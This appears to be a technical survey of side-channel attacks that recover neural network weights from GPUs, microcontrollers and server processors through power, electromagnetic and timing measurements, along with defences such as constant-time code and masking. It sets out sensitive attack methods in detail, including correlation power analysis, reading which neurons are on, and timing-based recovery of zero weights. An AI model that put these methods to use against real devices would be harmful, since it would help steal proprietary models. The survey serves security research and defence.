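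The researchers suggest two ways to continue the extraction. ReLU produces many zeros, so an attacker could record traces for many random inputs and keep only those in which the unwanted values happen to be zero. The attacker could also calculate inputs that make those values zero. The researchers tried neither method and don't know whether the second would work in deeper layers. They think a full extraction would take more computing power than they have, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

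### The attack's conditions and NVIDIA's reply

The attacker must know the model's architecture and inputs, and needs physical access to open the device and remove its heat sink. With a second, identical device, the attacker can find out in advance when the target leaks information. The researchers believe an attacker could do without the second device by trying every possible partial sum, but this would take much longer.

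The target network had random, untrained weights and no commercial value. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that such networks are poor substitutes for trained ones.

A change to TensorRT could make the attack harder with little overhead. TensorRT normally starts each partial sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started from the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which means up to 4.3 billion combinations with 16-bit numbers. This change would not work for the 8-bit networks, because their biases are floating-point numbers and can't go into a register that holds an integer sum.

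NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. A company can follow this advice for machines in its own building, but it is of little use to a manufacturer that sells a camera or drone with a model inside, because the customer may be the attacker.

### Kraken: measuring the whole warp

BarraCUDA predicted the signal of one thread and treated all the others as noise. Kraken (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by predicting the signals of many threads together. It also attacked tensor cores, which BarraCUDA had avoided.

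They attacked a two-layer network with 8-bit weights on a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and located the streaming multiprocessors in the image so they could place the probe close to the registers that store the tensor cores' results. Warp scheduling was uncertain, so they averaged the signal over three to five clock cycles to make the exact cycle in which a warp ran matter less.

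A single tensor core instruction in this network multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs and stores the results in 16 registers. The new leakage model adds up the bits that change in all of them:

P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

All 16 terms depend on the same unknown weight, so the attacker still has only 256 candidates to test. If the terms vary independently and contribute equally to the signal, predicting all 16 instead of one makes the correlation √16 = 4 times as high. The number of traces needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so ideally the attacker would need a sixteenth as many.

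The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. Each result depended on four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. They did not attack the second layer, where inputs cannot be directly set to zero.

It is unclear how much Kraken improves on BarraCUDA. Kraken gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA needed millions mainly for 16-bit weights. For 8-bit weights on the same type of GPU, it needed about 300,000 on average. By these figures, Kraken needed either about a third as many traces or about the same number. However, its target was more difficult, because the tensor cores did more work in parallel and the GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

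### Combining several moments

A convolution filter moves across the image, so the GPU uses each of its weights many times during a run. BarraCUDA used only one of these moments for each weight. Horvath and colleagues combined several from the same trace. For two moments, x and y, they added the predictions and combined the measured signals, t, like this:

t_combined = (t_x + t_y)²

They adapted this from attacks on masked encryption, where an attacker has to combine several measurements to learn anything about the key. A neural network already leaks information at each moment, so combining moments only reduces the number of traces needed. In one example that combined three moments, the correct value of a weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

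The method isn't specific to GPUs, since any device that runs a convolution reuses the same weights. But the attacker must find a probe position where several of these uses are visible. On the Orin Nano, every active streaming multiprocessor leaked some weights, but only some leaked all of them.

### A language model measured from one metre away

Horvath and colleagues also measured a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, from a distance. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose weights Meta publishes. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the card, then 100 centimetres away with a sheet of glass in between. A radio receiver picked up a narrow band around 2,565 MHz, the card's standard boost clock frequency.

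A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and runs through all its layers once for each, so the researchers could easily count the tokens in the trace. The traces also became longer when the model processed more texts at once.

To test whether weights leak at this distance, the researchers chose the query, key and value matrices in the first layer. Each stored result depended on eight weights. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew the first seven and had to find only the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the traces for each input.

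At 100 centimetres and through the glass, the correct value ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key matrix and twelfth for the value matrix. The attack thus recovered one weight and narrowed two others to a few candidates. Random guessing would rank the correct value around 2,550th on average, so the signal was real. The results were better at 25 centimetres without the glass, even with half as many traces.

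This is a long way from stealing a language model. If the attacker did not know the other seven weights, he could hold their inputs constant and guess their combined contribution as a single 32-bit number. With 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight, he would have to test about 22 trillion combinations, roughly 600 million times as many as BarraCUDA tested for a 16-bit weight. But he can't hold the inputs constant just by choosing the text, because the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. BarraCUDA suggests that he might need to disturb the chip with a laser or attack the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores. It describes the experiment as a proof of concept with limited practical use, and says a metal enclosure should block the signal at a distance.

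### Stealing only the fine-tuned weights

A thief may not need to recover a whole language model. Many companies start with a public model and fine-tune it for their own purpose. With LoRA, a common method that produces low-rank adapters, the public weights stay as they are and training adds two narrow matrices, A and B, to a large matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million weights. With adapters of rank 8, A and B each contain 8 × 2,000 weights, or 32,000 in total. The thief can download W and only has to recover the 32,000. At BarraCUDA's five minutes per weight, this would take one GPU about 111 days, compared with 38 years for all of W. A real model has many such matrices, but the proportion stays the same.

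Horvath and colleagues made this argument in *Kraken* but did not extract any adapter weights. The three weights they looked for belonged to the public Llama model. LoRA reduces the number of weights a thief has to recover but doesn't make each one easier to measure.

The developer can also add BA to W before installing the model. The GPU then multiplies only by the sum, W′, so A and B never appear separately in its calculations. The thief would have to recover weights of W′ instead, though he could still test the candidates closest to the public weights first.

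## How far weight recovery gets on a complete trained model

*BarraCUDA* estimated that recovering a complete model would cost $50,000 to $60,000, assuming that deep layers are as easy to attack as the first ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, by Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, shows that deep layers are much harder to attack. Some of these researchers also developed the attacks in *CSI NN* and *BarraCUDA*.

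### An attacker with perfect measurements

The researchers simulated an attacker who has no trouble with probes, unstable clocks or noise. For each image, they calculated every partial sum in the network and counted the bits that changed from one sum to the next. These counts make up the simulated trace. The attacker knows the architecture and the images, and uses correlation power analysis (CPA) to test all 16-bit floating-point values between about −5 and 5 for each weight.

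However, the attacker has to rely on the weights he has already recovered, so his earlier mistakes can mislead him. BarraCUDA had used the correct earlier values instead. But the simulation gives the attacker the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers, so he doesn't have to recover them.

The main target was a trained network with six convolution layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights. It classifies small photographs from the public CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy.

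Under the same ideal conditions, an attacker can recover a complete key of AES, the standard encryption method, from fewer than ten traces. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover the network exactly. The attacker recovered the first layer completely with relatively few traces, but errors remained in several deeper layers. The traces contained no noise, so the errors must come from the way neural networks calculate.

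### Rounding hides the difference between neighbouring weights

A 16-bit floating-point number has only ten bits for its fraction, so the values it can represent have gaps between them. The gaps are about 0.00098 wide between 1 and 2, and about 0.0078 between 8 and 16. The processor rounds every result to the nearest value it can represent.

Suppose the attacker has to decide whether a weight is 1 or the next available number, 1.00098:

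| Previous partial sum | Input | New sum if the weight is 1 | New sum if the weight is 1.00098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00098 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 1.0039 | 9 | 9.0078 |

When the previous sum is 8 and the input is 1, both weights give the same result, so even a perfect measurement can't distinguish them. With an input of 1.0039, one of the sums rounds up to the next available number, and the results differ. The attacker needs at least one such input among his traces, and the rarer these inputs are, the more traces he has to collect.

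Later weights in a filter are harder to recover because partial sums tend to grow as the processor adds more products. If the sum is large enough, rounding erases a small product, just as it can erase a small bias. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with whichever of its two neighbouring values was harder to tell apart from it. The two gave identical products for about a quarter of the inputs. After the addition, the sums were identical for about half of the inputs at a filter's second weight, and for nearly all of them at the last weights.

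AES avoids this problem because it calculates with whole bytes and never rounds. Its designers also made sure that a small change in the key changes the results thoroughly, so a nearly correct guess looks as wrong as any other.

The exact 32-bit weight that Fillo and colleagues recovered from a microcontroller was the first in its neuron, where the partial sum starts from zero and the addition causes no rounding. But candidates that differ from the first weight only in the exponent are hard to rule out, a problem that also affected that attack. In at least 98% of cases in the simulation, the number of 1 bits in these candidates' products differed from the number in the true products by at most one, a difference that noise easily hides.

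### Deeper layers see less varied data

A trained network gradually discards detail. Two photographs of dogs may differ in every pixel, but the values calculated from them become more alike towards the output, because both should lead to the answer "dog". ReLU also turns many values into zeros. CPA depends on varied input values, since each new one gives the attacker another way to test candidate weights.

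Suppose the first input of a neuron in a deep layer is always 0 or 2. An input of 0 gives a product of 0 for any weight. With an input of 2, candidate weights of 3, 5 and 7 give products of 6, 10 and 14 (110, 1010 and 1110 in binary), which contain two, two and three 1 bits. Each candidate therefore gives no 1 bits for one input and a few for the other. Correlation ignores the size of that difference, so all three candidates reach 1.00. A million more traces with the same two inputs wouldn't separate them, but a single input of 5 would.

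With 10,000 traces, images of random pixels led to many more errors in the deeper layers than photographs similar to the training data did. Earlier experiments had mostly used random inputs. A real attacker can often guess what kind of image a product expects, so he could collect suitable photographs.

Untrained networks are a poor test for the same reason. When Qaiss and colleagues chose the weights at random between −5 and 5, as in the BarraCUDA experiments, the values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the largest 16-bit number. With the default starting weights of the programming library PyTorch, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the data lost its variety, and the attacker got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolution layer onwards.

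In convolution layers, the attacker can make up for some of the missing variety in the inputs. A filter applies the same weights to different inputs at each position in the image, so the attacker can target each weight at the position where its inputs vary most. With 40,000 traces, this method produced a working copy of VGG-11, while an attack that always used the same position failed.

### A working copy needs far fewer traces

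Although 150,000 traces did not give exact recovery of the eight-layer network, 5,000 gave a copy about as accurate as the original. The researchers also attacked two larger networks trained on the same kind of photographs:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
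| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | 200,000 not enough |

These figures assume that the signal follows the Hamming distance. If it followed the Hamming weight, the main target would need 20,000 traces.

An almost correct network still works, unlike an almost correct key, because many errors disappear as it calculates. If a neuron's sum should be −0.30 and the copy gets −0.31, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding prevents exact recovery of the weights, but it also reduces the effect of the resulting errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a filter to the next available number, more than 80% of the partial sums returned to their correct values within a few additions.

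In VGG-11's next-to-last layer, certain inputs were always zero, so the attacker couldn't recover the weights that multiply them. For the same reason, those weights never affect the network's answer.

Wrong signs are more serious. If all inputs are positive, a neuron gives almost the same bit counts when all its signs are reversed. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack recovered a neuron in the last layer of the main target with its signs reversed, so the copied model consistently misclassified one of the ten categories. The thief can detect this with a few labelled photographs and correct the signs.

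The working copies were also good enough for preparing attacks on the original. The researchers slightly altered photographs to fool a copy made from 5,000 traces. These photographs fooled the original about as often as ones prepared with the original's own weights.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 320,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Either the growth slows, or the later layers can contain more errors without harm. The failure on ResNet-18 is better evidence that depth matters, because ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers.

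The attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. The researchers doubt that their method could work on large language models such as GPT-3, whose 96 layers are more complicated.

### What a thief can do with the first layers

An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can tell where the attack failed, because the best candidate no longer stands out clearly from the others. He can keep the recovered layers and train the rest himself. In the experiments, this greatly reduced the number of labelled photographs he needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. He needed fewer photographs when he had recovered more layers.

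The saving may be smaller in practice. The researchers trained the missing layers on CIFAR-10, the same dataset used to train the original networks, but a thief would not have the original training data if it were secret. They also compared the result with training from scratch, whereas a thief could adapt a public network built for a similar task.

### Adding the noise of a real GPU

The simulated signal can change by at most 16 bits at a time because the numbers are 16 bits long. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed for a working copy of the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. With 8 bits of noise, it took about 400,000 traces, and with 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough.

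A real GPU is far noisier. The researchers could not read the noise level directly from BarraCUDA's data, so they simulated its attack on an untrained network and adjusted the noise until the success rate matched BarraCUDA's. Noise with a standard deviation of 850 bits gave the best match.

They then attacked a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet-B0, at this noise level. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second, or about five of 288. In the matching simulation of the untrained network, the rates had been 86% and 76%. This time the weights were trained, the inputs were photographs instead of random data, and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier results. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The result was similar for the eight-layer network, where the attack recovered 38.3% of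 the first layer.

The percentages count only weights that match bit for bit, so some of the others may have been close to the true values. Even so, this result is the strongest evidence that BarraCUDA does not prove an attacker can steal a whole network from a GPU.

### Where the simulation does not apply

The noise level comes from a GPU with hundreds of threads. A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, so its signal is much clearer. In 2019, *CSI NN*, by Batina and colleagues, reported extracting working copies of complete trained networks from such a chip, including a seven-layer convolutional network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* nevertheless lists *CSI NN* among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from shallow layers. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in *CSI NN*, although Joud and colleagues had already criticised the gaps in that paper's account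 of the procedure.

The simulated attacker also uses only one moment in the trace for each weight. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues combined several moments so that they needed fewer traces, and this should help against trained networks too.

Qaiss and colleagues leave networks with integer weights to future work, but suggest that these may be easier to attack. Integer sums need no rounding if the register is large enough, so neighbouring weights stay distinguishable. The lack of variety in deeper layers would still be an obstacle. Integer networks are common in closed devices, and the Edge TPU runs only integer networks. The seven-layer network that Batina and colleagues copied had 8-bit weights, which suggests that such networks are vulnerable on small processors. On GPUs, the Kraken attack recovered every 8-bit weight in a network's first layer but did not continue to the second.

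### Reading which neurons are on

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover weights without testing candidate values. The attacker measures a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions to determine whether each neuron is on or off. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero.

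This builds on the mathematical attacks that use only queries, in which the attacker looks for bends in the network's output. Such an attacker can't see directly which neuron caused a bend, and if the device returns only a label, the bends are hard to find at all. With a probe, he can watch each neuron separately. The attack works as follows:

1. Record the emissions of the ReLU function for many random inputs, and let a clustering program sort the recordings into two groups. One group belongs to neurons that are on and the other to neurons that are off, but the attacker doesn't yet know which is which.
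2. Find two inputs that put the same neuron into different groups. Test the input halfway between them, and keep halving the distance until the point where the neuron switches is almost exact.
3. At this point, the neuron's sum is zero, which gives one equation for its weights and bias. Collect enough points and solve the equations.
4. Continue with the next layer, as in CPA.

Take the neuron from the earlier example, with the secret values w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and b = 6. The attacker finds that it switches when the inputs are (−2, 0) and when they are (0, 6). This gives him two equations:

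−2w₁ + b = 0

6w₂ + b = 0

So b = 2w₁ and w₂ = −w₁/3. As in the query-only attack, the size of the remaining common factor doesn't matter, but a wrong sign would switch the neuron on whenever it should be off. The attacker knows which neurons are in the same group, so he needs only one guess for the whole layer. He tries both possibilities and keeps the one that makes the next layer's equations consistent.

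Some neurons almost never switch. If a neuron is always off, the attacker replaces its output with zero, and if it is always on, he can recover its weights together with those of the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so he trains it on the inputs he has already used and the labels the device returned.

Coqueret and colleagues measured success by fidelity, the share of 10,000 test photographs for which the copy and the original chose the same one of ten categories:

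| Network | Weights | Number format | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 935,370 | 64-bit | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 32-bit | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet V1 | 5,234 | 32-bit | 400,000 | 88.4% |

When the researchers instead trained a copy of the MobileNet on the same queries and labels, its fidelity was only 21.1%. Most of the attack's remaining error came from the last layer. With the original's last layer, the attack's copy reached 99.56% fidelity.

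However, the complete extractions of these networks assumed that every neuron's state was read correctly, instead of using real emissions. The researchers did measure emissions from a chip with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor to test how well they could read the states of 12 neurons. A single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. At four bytes per weight, the network with 1.7 million weights would take up about 6.9 MB, more than the microcontroller's 2 MB of permanent memory.

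Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, and a single wrong reading can make the result wrong. If readings are 85.9% accurate, only 0.2% of the points would be right. A majority vote over 13 traces would raise the accuracy of a reading above 99.9% and the share of correct points to about 96%. The MobileNet would then need about 5 million traces and the largest network almost 900 million. Each neuron in the largest network's first layer requires 3,073 points, of which about 120 would still be wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest finding the wrong points by solving the equations for many subsets of the points, but they have not tested this.

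Small errors also build up from layer to layer, as they do in query-only attacks. In the 32-bit MobileNet, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. With 64-bit numbers, it stayed below 0.0001. Less precise number formats might therefore make the attack harder, and Coqueret and colleagues consider networks with rounded weights the most important case still to study.

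An earlier attack, *Leaky Nets*, used the duration of the ReLU function to find switching points on microcontrollers. According to *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), it recovered networks with floating-point, fixed-point (integers with a fixed scale) and binary numbers on three different processors. The software that Coqueret and colleagues attacked already used a ReLU with constant duration. To avoid a branch, it turns the sign of the sum into 32 identical bits, which are all 1 for a positive sum and all 0 for a negative one. This large difference in the number of 1 bits gives the attacker a signal even though the timing is constant.

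The attack also depends on the processor handling one neuron at a time in a known order. GPUs, FPGAs and chips like the Edge TPU process many neurons at once, and Coqueret and colleagues have not shown that an attacker could read the individual states on such hardware.

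## Timing leaks and constant-time execution

An attacker usually needs equipment close to the device to measure its power use or radiation. Running time is easier to measure, because a program can read the clock of the machine it runs on, and the customer of an online service can time its answers. If a model takes longer with some numbers than with others, the attacker may learn something about those numbers without touching the hardware.

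### Why duration depends on the data

The obvious way to write ReLU contains a branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths:

```
if s > 0:
    output = s
else:
    output = 0
```

The two paths often take different numbers of clock cycles, so the duration shows whether the neuron is on or off. Functions such as sigmoid and tanh have more branches because they calculate an exponential and handle very large and very small numbers separately.

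Some programs and chips also save time by skipping multiplications by zero:

```
for each input x and its weight w:
    if x ≠ 0 and w ≠ 0:
        s = s + w · x
```

The loop finishes sooner when there are more zeros. Zeros are common because ReLU produces them and developers often set unimportant weights to zero.

Arithmetic itself can also vary in speed. The ATmega328P, one of the microcontrollers in *CSI NN*, has no circuit for floating-point numbers, so software does this work. It converts a whole number from 1 to 255 like this:

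```
z = input / 128
e = 7
while z < 1:
    z = 2 · z
    e = e − 1
```

The result is z · 2ᵉ. An input of 200 skips the loop, while an input of 3 goes through it six times. Floating-point multiplication on this chip also takes longer for some numbers than others, and one of the two numbers being multiplied is a secret weight.

### Timing on microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues identified activation functions by their duration. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, the preprint of that work, give the times for 2,000 random inputs between −2 and 2:

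| Activation function | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) | Average (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 210.7 | 184.9 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 222.1 | 189.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 877.2 | 813.7 |

ReLU and softmax are easy to recognise from their timing. Tanh and sigmoid have similar average times, but the times for tanh are more symmetrical between positive and negative inputs. Identifying the activation function reveals part of the architecture but none of the weights.

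In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan used timing to recover the weights too. One of their examples is a neuron with whole-number weights between −8 and 7 and inputs from 0 to 255. Its secret bias is 108, and its weights include −1, −3, −7 and 4.

The attacker sets all the inputs to zero and can tell from how long ReLU takes that the bias is positive. He then raises one input at a time until the time changes, which means the sum is no longer positive. This happens at 108 for the first input, 36 for the second and 16 for the third. Since the bias can't exceed 128, only a bias of 108 and a weight of −1 fit the first result. The other two weights must then be −3 and −7.

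The positive weight needs an extra step, because raising its input can't switch the neuron off. The attacker holds the first input at 200, which makes the sum 108 − 200 = −92. The attacker then raises the fourth input until the neuron switches on at 23, so the weight is 92/23 = 4. With ordinary queries, a common factor would remain unknown, but here the limits on the whole numbers leave only one solution.

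For floating-point weights, the researchers also timed the multiplications. On the ATmega328P, each weight's fraction produced its own pattern of durations across different inputs, which the researchers matched against a table they had already measured. They then worked out the exponents from the ReLU times. In a two-layer network for handwritten digits, they recovered floating-point weights with an error below 1%, and fixed-point and binary weights exactly.

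This attack doesn't need the statistical analysis used in CPA, but the attacker has to time each operation separately. The researchers did this with power traces, so they still needed access to the device. They expected the method to be hard to apply to FPGAs and dedicated chips, where many operations run at once.

### Counting instructions on a server

Someone who controls a server's operating system can observe individual operations without a probe. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked a neural network inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment for server processors. They interrupted the protected program after every instruction to count how many instructions each activation function took.

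The network's first layer used the exponential function. The software library returns early if the result would be too large to store, which happens when the function's input exceeds 88.72168. Suppose a neuron has one weight and no bias, and the attacker finds that the early return begins at an input of 3.2164. The weight is then 88.72168/3.2164, or about 27.58. If the neuron has more weights and a bias, the attacker collects several such points and solves the equations together.

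The researchers recovered all 1,200 weights and biases of the first layer. About 20 queries per parameter, or 24,000 in total, brought the average error below 1%, although some values were still far off. In another network, they could not recover the second layer because they didn't know the signs of the sums. The attack also relies on very large inputs, which a program could reject or scale down.

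### Finding zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Intel's server processors have included a matrix unit called AMX since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable chips. It performs up to 1,024 multiplications and additions of 8-bit numbers per cycle. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reported that AMX works faster when its operands contain zeros. A program with 1,000 matrix multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all of them were.

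They used this difference to find out which of 64 weights were zero. A non-zero input takes extra time only if its weight is also non-zero. The attacker exploits this as follows:

1. Choose at random which of the 64 inputs are zero, and time the model's response.
2. Swap the zeros and non-zeros, and time it again.
3. If the difference is large enough, keep the slower of the two inputs. For each position, record whether the kept input was zero or non-zero there.
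4. Repeat this many times. If a weight is zero, its input will have been zero about as often as non-zero in the kept inputs. If the weight is not zero, its input will have been non-zero more often.

After five minutes, the success rate was 60%, which is little better than guessing if half the weights are zero. After 50 minutes, it was 100%. The attacker needed neither special privileges nor access to the model's answers.

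However, the network had only one layer. In a larger network, every layer would contribute to the response time, and the attacker couldn't directly choose the inputs of the deeper ones. The attacker also ran a program on the same server and could choose the model's inputs. The timing differences were large enough to measure well only when AMX had been idle for a while. *GATEBLEED* (2025) also found that AMX's speed depends on how recently a program used it.

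The attack also reveals only which weights are zero. If half of the 64 weights are zero and the rest are 8-bit integers, the attacker still has to choose among 255 values for each of the other 32, or about 10⁷⁷ combinations. At the same speed, finding the zeros among a million weights would take about a year and a half. If the developer has not set any weights to zero, the attack may reveal almost nothing.

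The pattern of zero weights could still help a thief who also has a probe, since he could skip those weights. It might also reveal how the developer made the network smaller. Dizani and colleagues suggest using it to prepare inputs that cause wrong answers, but they did not test this. Intel confirmed their findings.

### Writing constant-time code

Programmers of encryption software prevent timing leaks with constant-time code. When such code runs a neural network, the running time may depend on the network's size but must not depend on its weights or inputs. The code therefore has no branches that depend on secret values, its loops always run the same number of times, and it takes no shortcuts when multiplying by zero. It also accesses memory in an order that doesn't depend on secrets, because an observer may see which addresses a program uses even if the memory is encrypted.

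*Leaky Nets* gives a version of ReLU without a branch. For an 8-bit sum s, it is:

```
output = NOT(s >> 7) AND s
```

The operation `s >> 7` moves the bits seven places to the right and fills the empty places with copies of the sign bit, which is 1 for a negative number. NOT then flips every bit, and AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers.

| | s = −123 | s = 123 |
|---|---|---|
| s in binary | 10000101 | 01111011 |
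| s >> 7 | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| NOT(s >> 7) | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Output | 00000000 (0) | 01111011 (123) |

The processor performs the same three operations for both sums.

Code that looks safe may still contain a branch after compilation. Spielman and colleagues compiled the same ReLU twice for TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for small devices. The compiled code had no branch with the usual optimisation, but without optimisation it contained a jump that depended on the sign of the sum. A developer therefore has to check the machine code. A branch also defeated MACPruning, a defence that randomly skips multiplications.

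The researchers found no timing leaks in the four activation functions they tested in TensorFlow's CPU version, but they found one in PyTorch's sigmoid. They say the safe functions don't leak mainly because they were optimised for speed, so a later update could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

Even without branches, code can vary in running time if the processor's arithmetic does. *Leaky Nets* therefore replaces floating-point numbers with integers that share one exponent per layer. For example, the weights 1.75, −1.32 · 2⁻¹ and 1 · 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the program stores as integers on the same scale. The processor can then multiply and add them in a fixed number of steps.

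### What constant time costs

On the ATmega328P, this change doubled the time for one multiplication, from an average of 148 cycles to 300. But additions became simpler, so 25 multiplications with their additions took only 25% longer. The weights also needed a quarter less memory. The branch-free ReLU was slower than the original for fixed-point numbers but faster for floating-point ones, because it avoids a slow comparison.

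Networks with sigmoid or tanh may pay more. Batina and colleagues warn that calculating exponentials in constant time could slow a network down substantially.

Giving up zero-skipping substantially slows a network with many zeros. By the cycle counts in *THOR*, AMX would take about 18% longer if half the numbers were zero and 39% longer if all of them were. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that inference would take twice as long and each operation would use up to 25% more energy. The doubling is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements of the same unit, so the slowdown probably depends strongly on the program.

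Asher and colleagues studied a different leak, in online services that add private records to a customer's request before running a model. The records affect how many zeros ReLU produces, which affects the response time. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the researchers used the response time, the model's answer and other known facts to identify which of ten types of surgery a patient had had, and were right 70.3% of the time on average. They did not recover weights. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings and recommended software defences.

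A defence with lower overhead keeps zero-skipping but delays every answer until the longest possible calculation would have finished. This reduced performance by 7.24% on average and used little extra energy, because the processor is idle while it waits. The delay hides only the total duration, so an attacker with a probe could still see when the calculation itself ends.

Dizani and colleagues propose keeping AMX active all the time, because the differences are hard to measure in that state. They estimate that this would use 2.59% to 12.33% more power but make the unit faster.

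### Hardware that enforces the rules

A processor can also check that software follows the rules of constant-time code. BliMe, a research design, tags secret data and every result calculated from it. If a program tries to use a tagged value as a branch condition or memory address, the processor stops it.

*Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (ElAtali, Jekel et al., 2024) extends BliMe to Gemmini, an open-source matrix accelerator. The extended version, Dolma, saves circuitry by using one tag per matrix row instead of one per number. Gemmini was convenient because it calculates ReLU in a fixed circuit and doesn't skip zeros. An accelerator that skips zeros would have to stop doing so for tagged data.

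In tests on an FPGA with ResNet-50, Dolma was 5.6% slower on average than the unprotected accelerator. Its estimated power consumption was 12% to 17% higher. The researchers also proved mathematically, for a model of the design, that tagged data cannot leak to software.

Dolma protects the users of a service from its operator. A user sends an encrypted image, the hardware decrypts and tags it, and the answer can leave only in encrypted form. The model's weights do not need a tag, because they belong to the operator.

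A model's owner could tag the weights instead, but under Dolma's rules the answers would then carry the owner's tag, and a customer couldn't read them. The accelerator also blocks operations that combine data with different secret tags, so it could not apply the owner's secret weights to a customer's secret image. Protecting both would require different rules. ElAtali and colleagues also exclude power analysis from their threat model, so it doesn't cover a customer who measures the accelerator's power use with a probe.

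### The signal that remains

A constant-time multiplication always takes the same number of cycles, but the number of bits that change still depends on the weight. *Leaky Nets* ran CPA on the constant-time multiplication in its own protected code and recovered both the sign and the size of a weight.

Their branch-free ReLU also leaked because its intermediate value, like that of the ReLU Coqueret and colleagues attacked, is all ones or all zeros, depending on the sign of the sum. A t-test like the one in *BarraCUDA* detected the difference after about 25 measurements.

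## Accelerators protected by masking

Masking addresses the leakage that remains in constant-time code by splitting each sensitive value into random shares. The device calculates with the shares, so no single number inside it depends on the secret. Designers have protected encryption keys this way for more than 20 years, and researchers began to build masked neural network accelerators in 2020.

### Calculating with shares

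To split the value 37, the device draws a random number from 0 to 255, such as 200, as the first share. The second share is 37 − 200 modulo 256, which is 93. (Modulo 256 means counting starts again at 0 after 255, so 200 + 93 = 293 becomes 37.) On the next run, the device draws a new number. If it is 14, the shares are 14 and 23. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so someone who sees only one share learns nothing about the value.

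Masking defeats ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA). The attacker still knows the inputs, but the weight now multiplies a random share he doesn't know, so he can't predict how many 1 bits the product will contain.

The device can calculate a weighted sum on each share separately. Take the inputs 37 and 12 with the weights 3 and 2, which should give 3 × 37 + 2 × 12 = 135:

| | First input | Second input | Weighted sum, modulo 256 |
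|---|---|---|---|
| First share | 200 | 50 | 188 |
| Second share | 93 | 218 | 203 |
| Both shares added, modulo 256 | 37 | 12 | 135 |

The device does twice the work, but the two calculations never have to meet.

ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the sum. A chip that stores signed numbers in eight bits uses 128 to 255 for the negative numbers −128 to −1. If the second share is 93, the value is 37 when the first share is 200, but −63 when the first share is 100. The sign depends on both shares, but adding them would expose the sum that the masking should hide. The circuit therefore has to compute the sign one bit at a time while keeping every carry masked.

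Boolean masking suits such work better. Its shares combine through XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ. For example, 37 = 200 ⊕ 237. The device can apply XOR to each share separately, but an AND of two masked bits a and b mixes the shares:

a · b = (a₀ ⊕ a₁) · (b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

With two shares, one AND gate becomes four, and the circuit needs a fresh random bit to keep the result masked. Three shares require nine AND gates, and four shares require 16. This is why *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of masking as quadratic in the number of shares.

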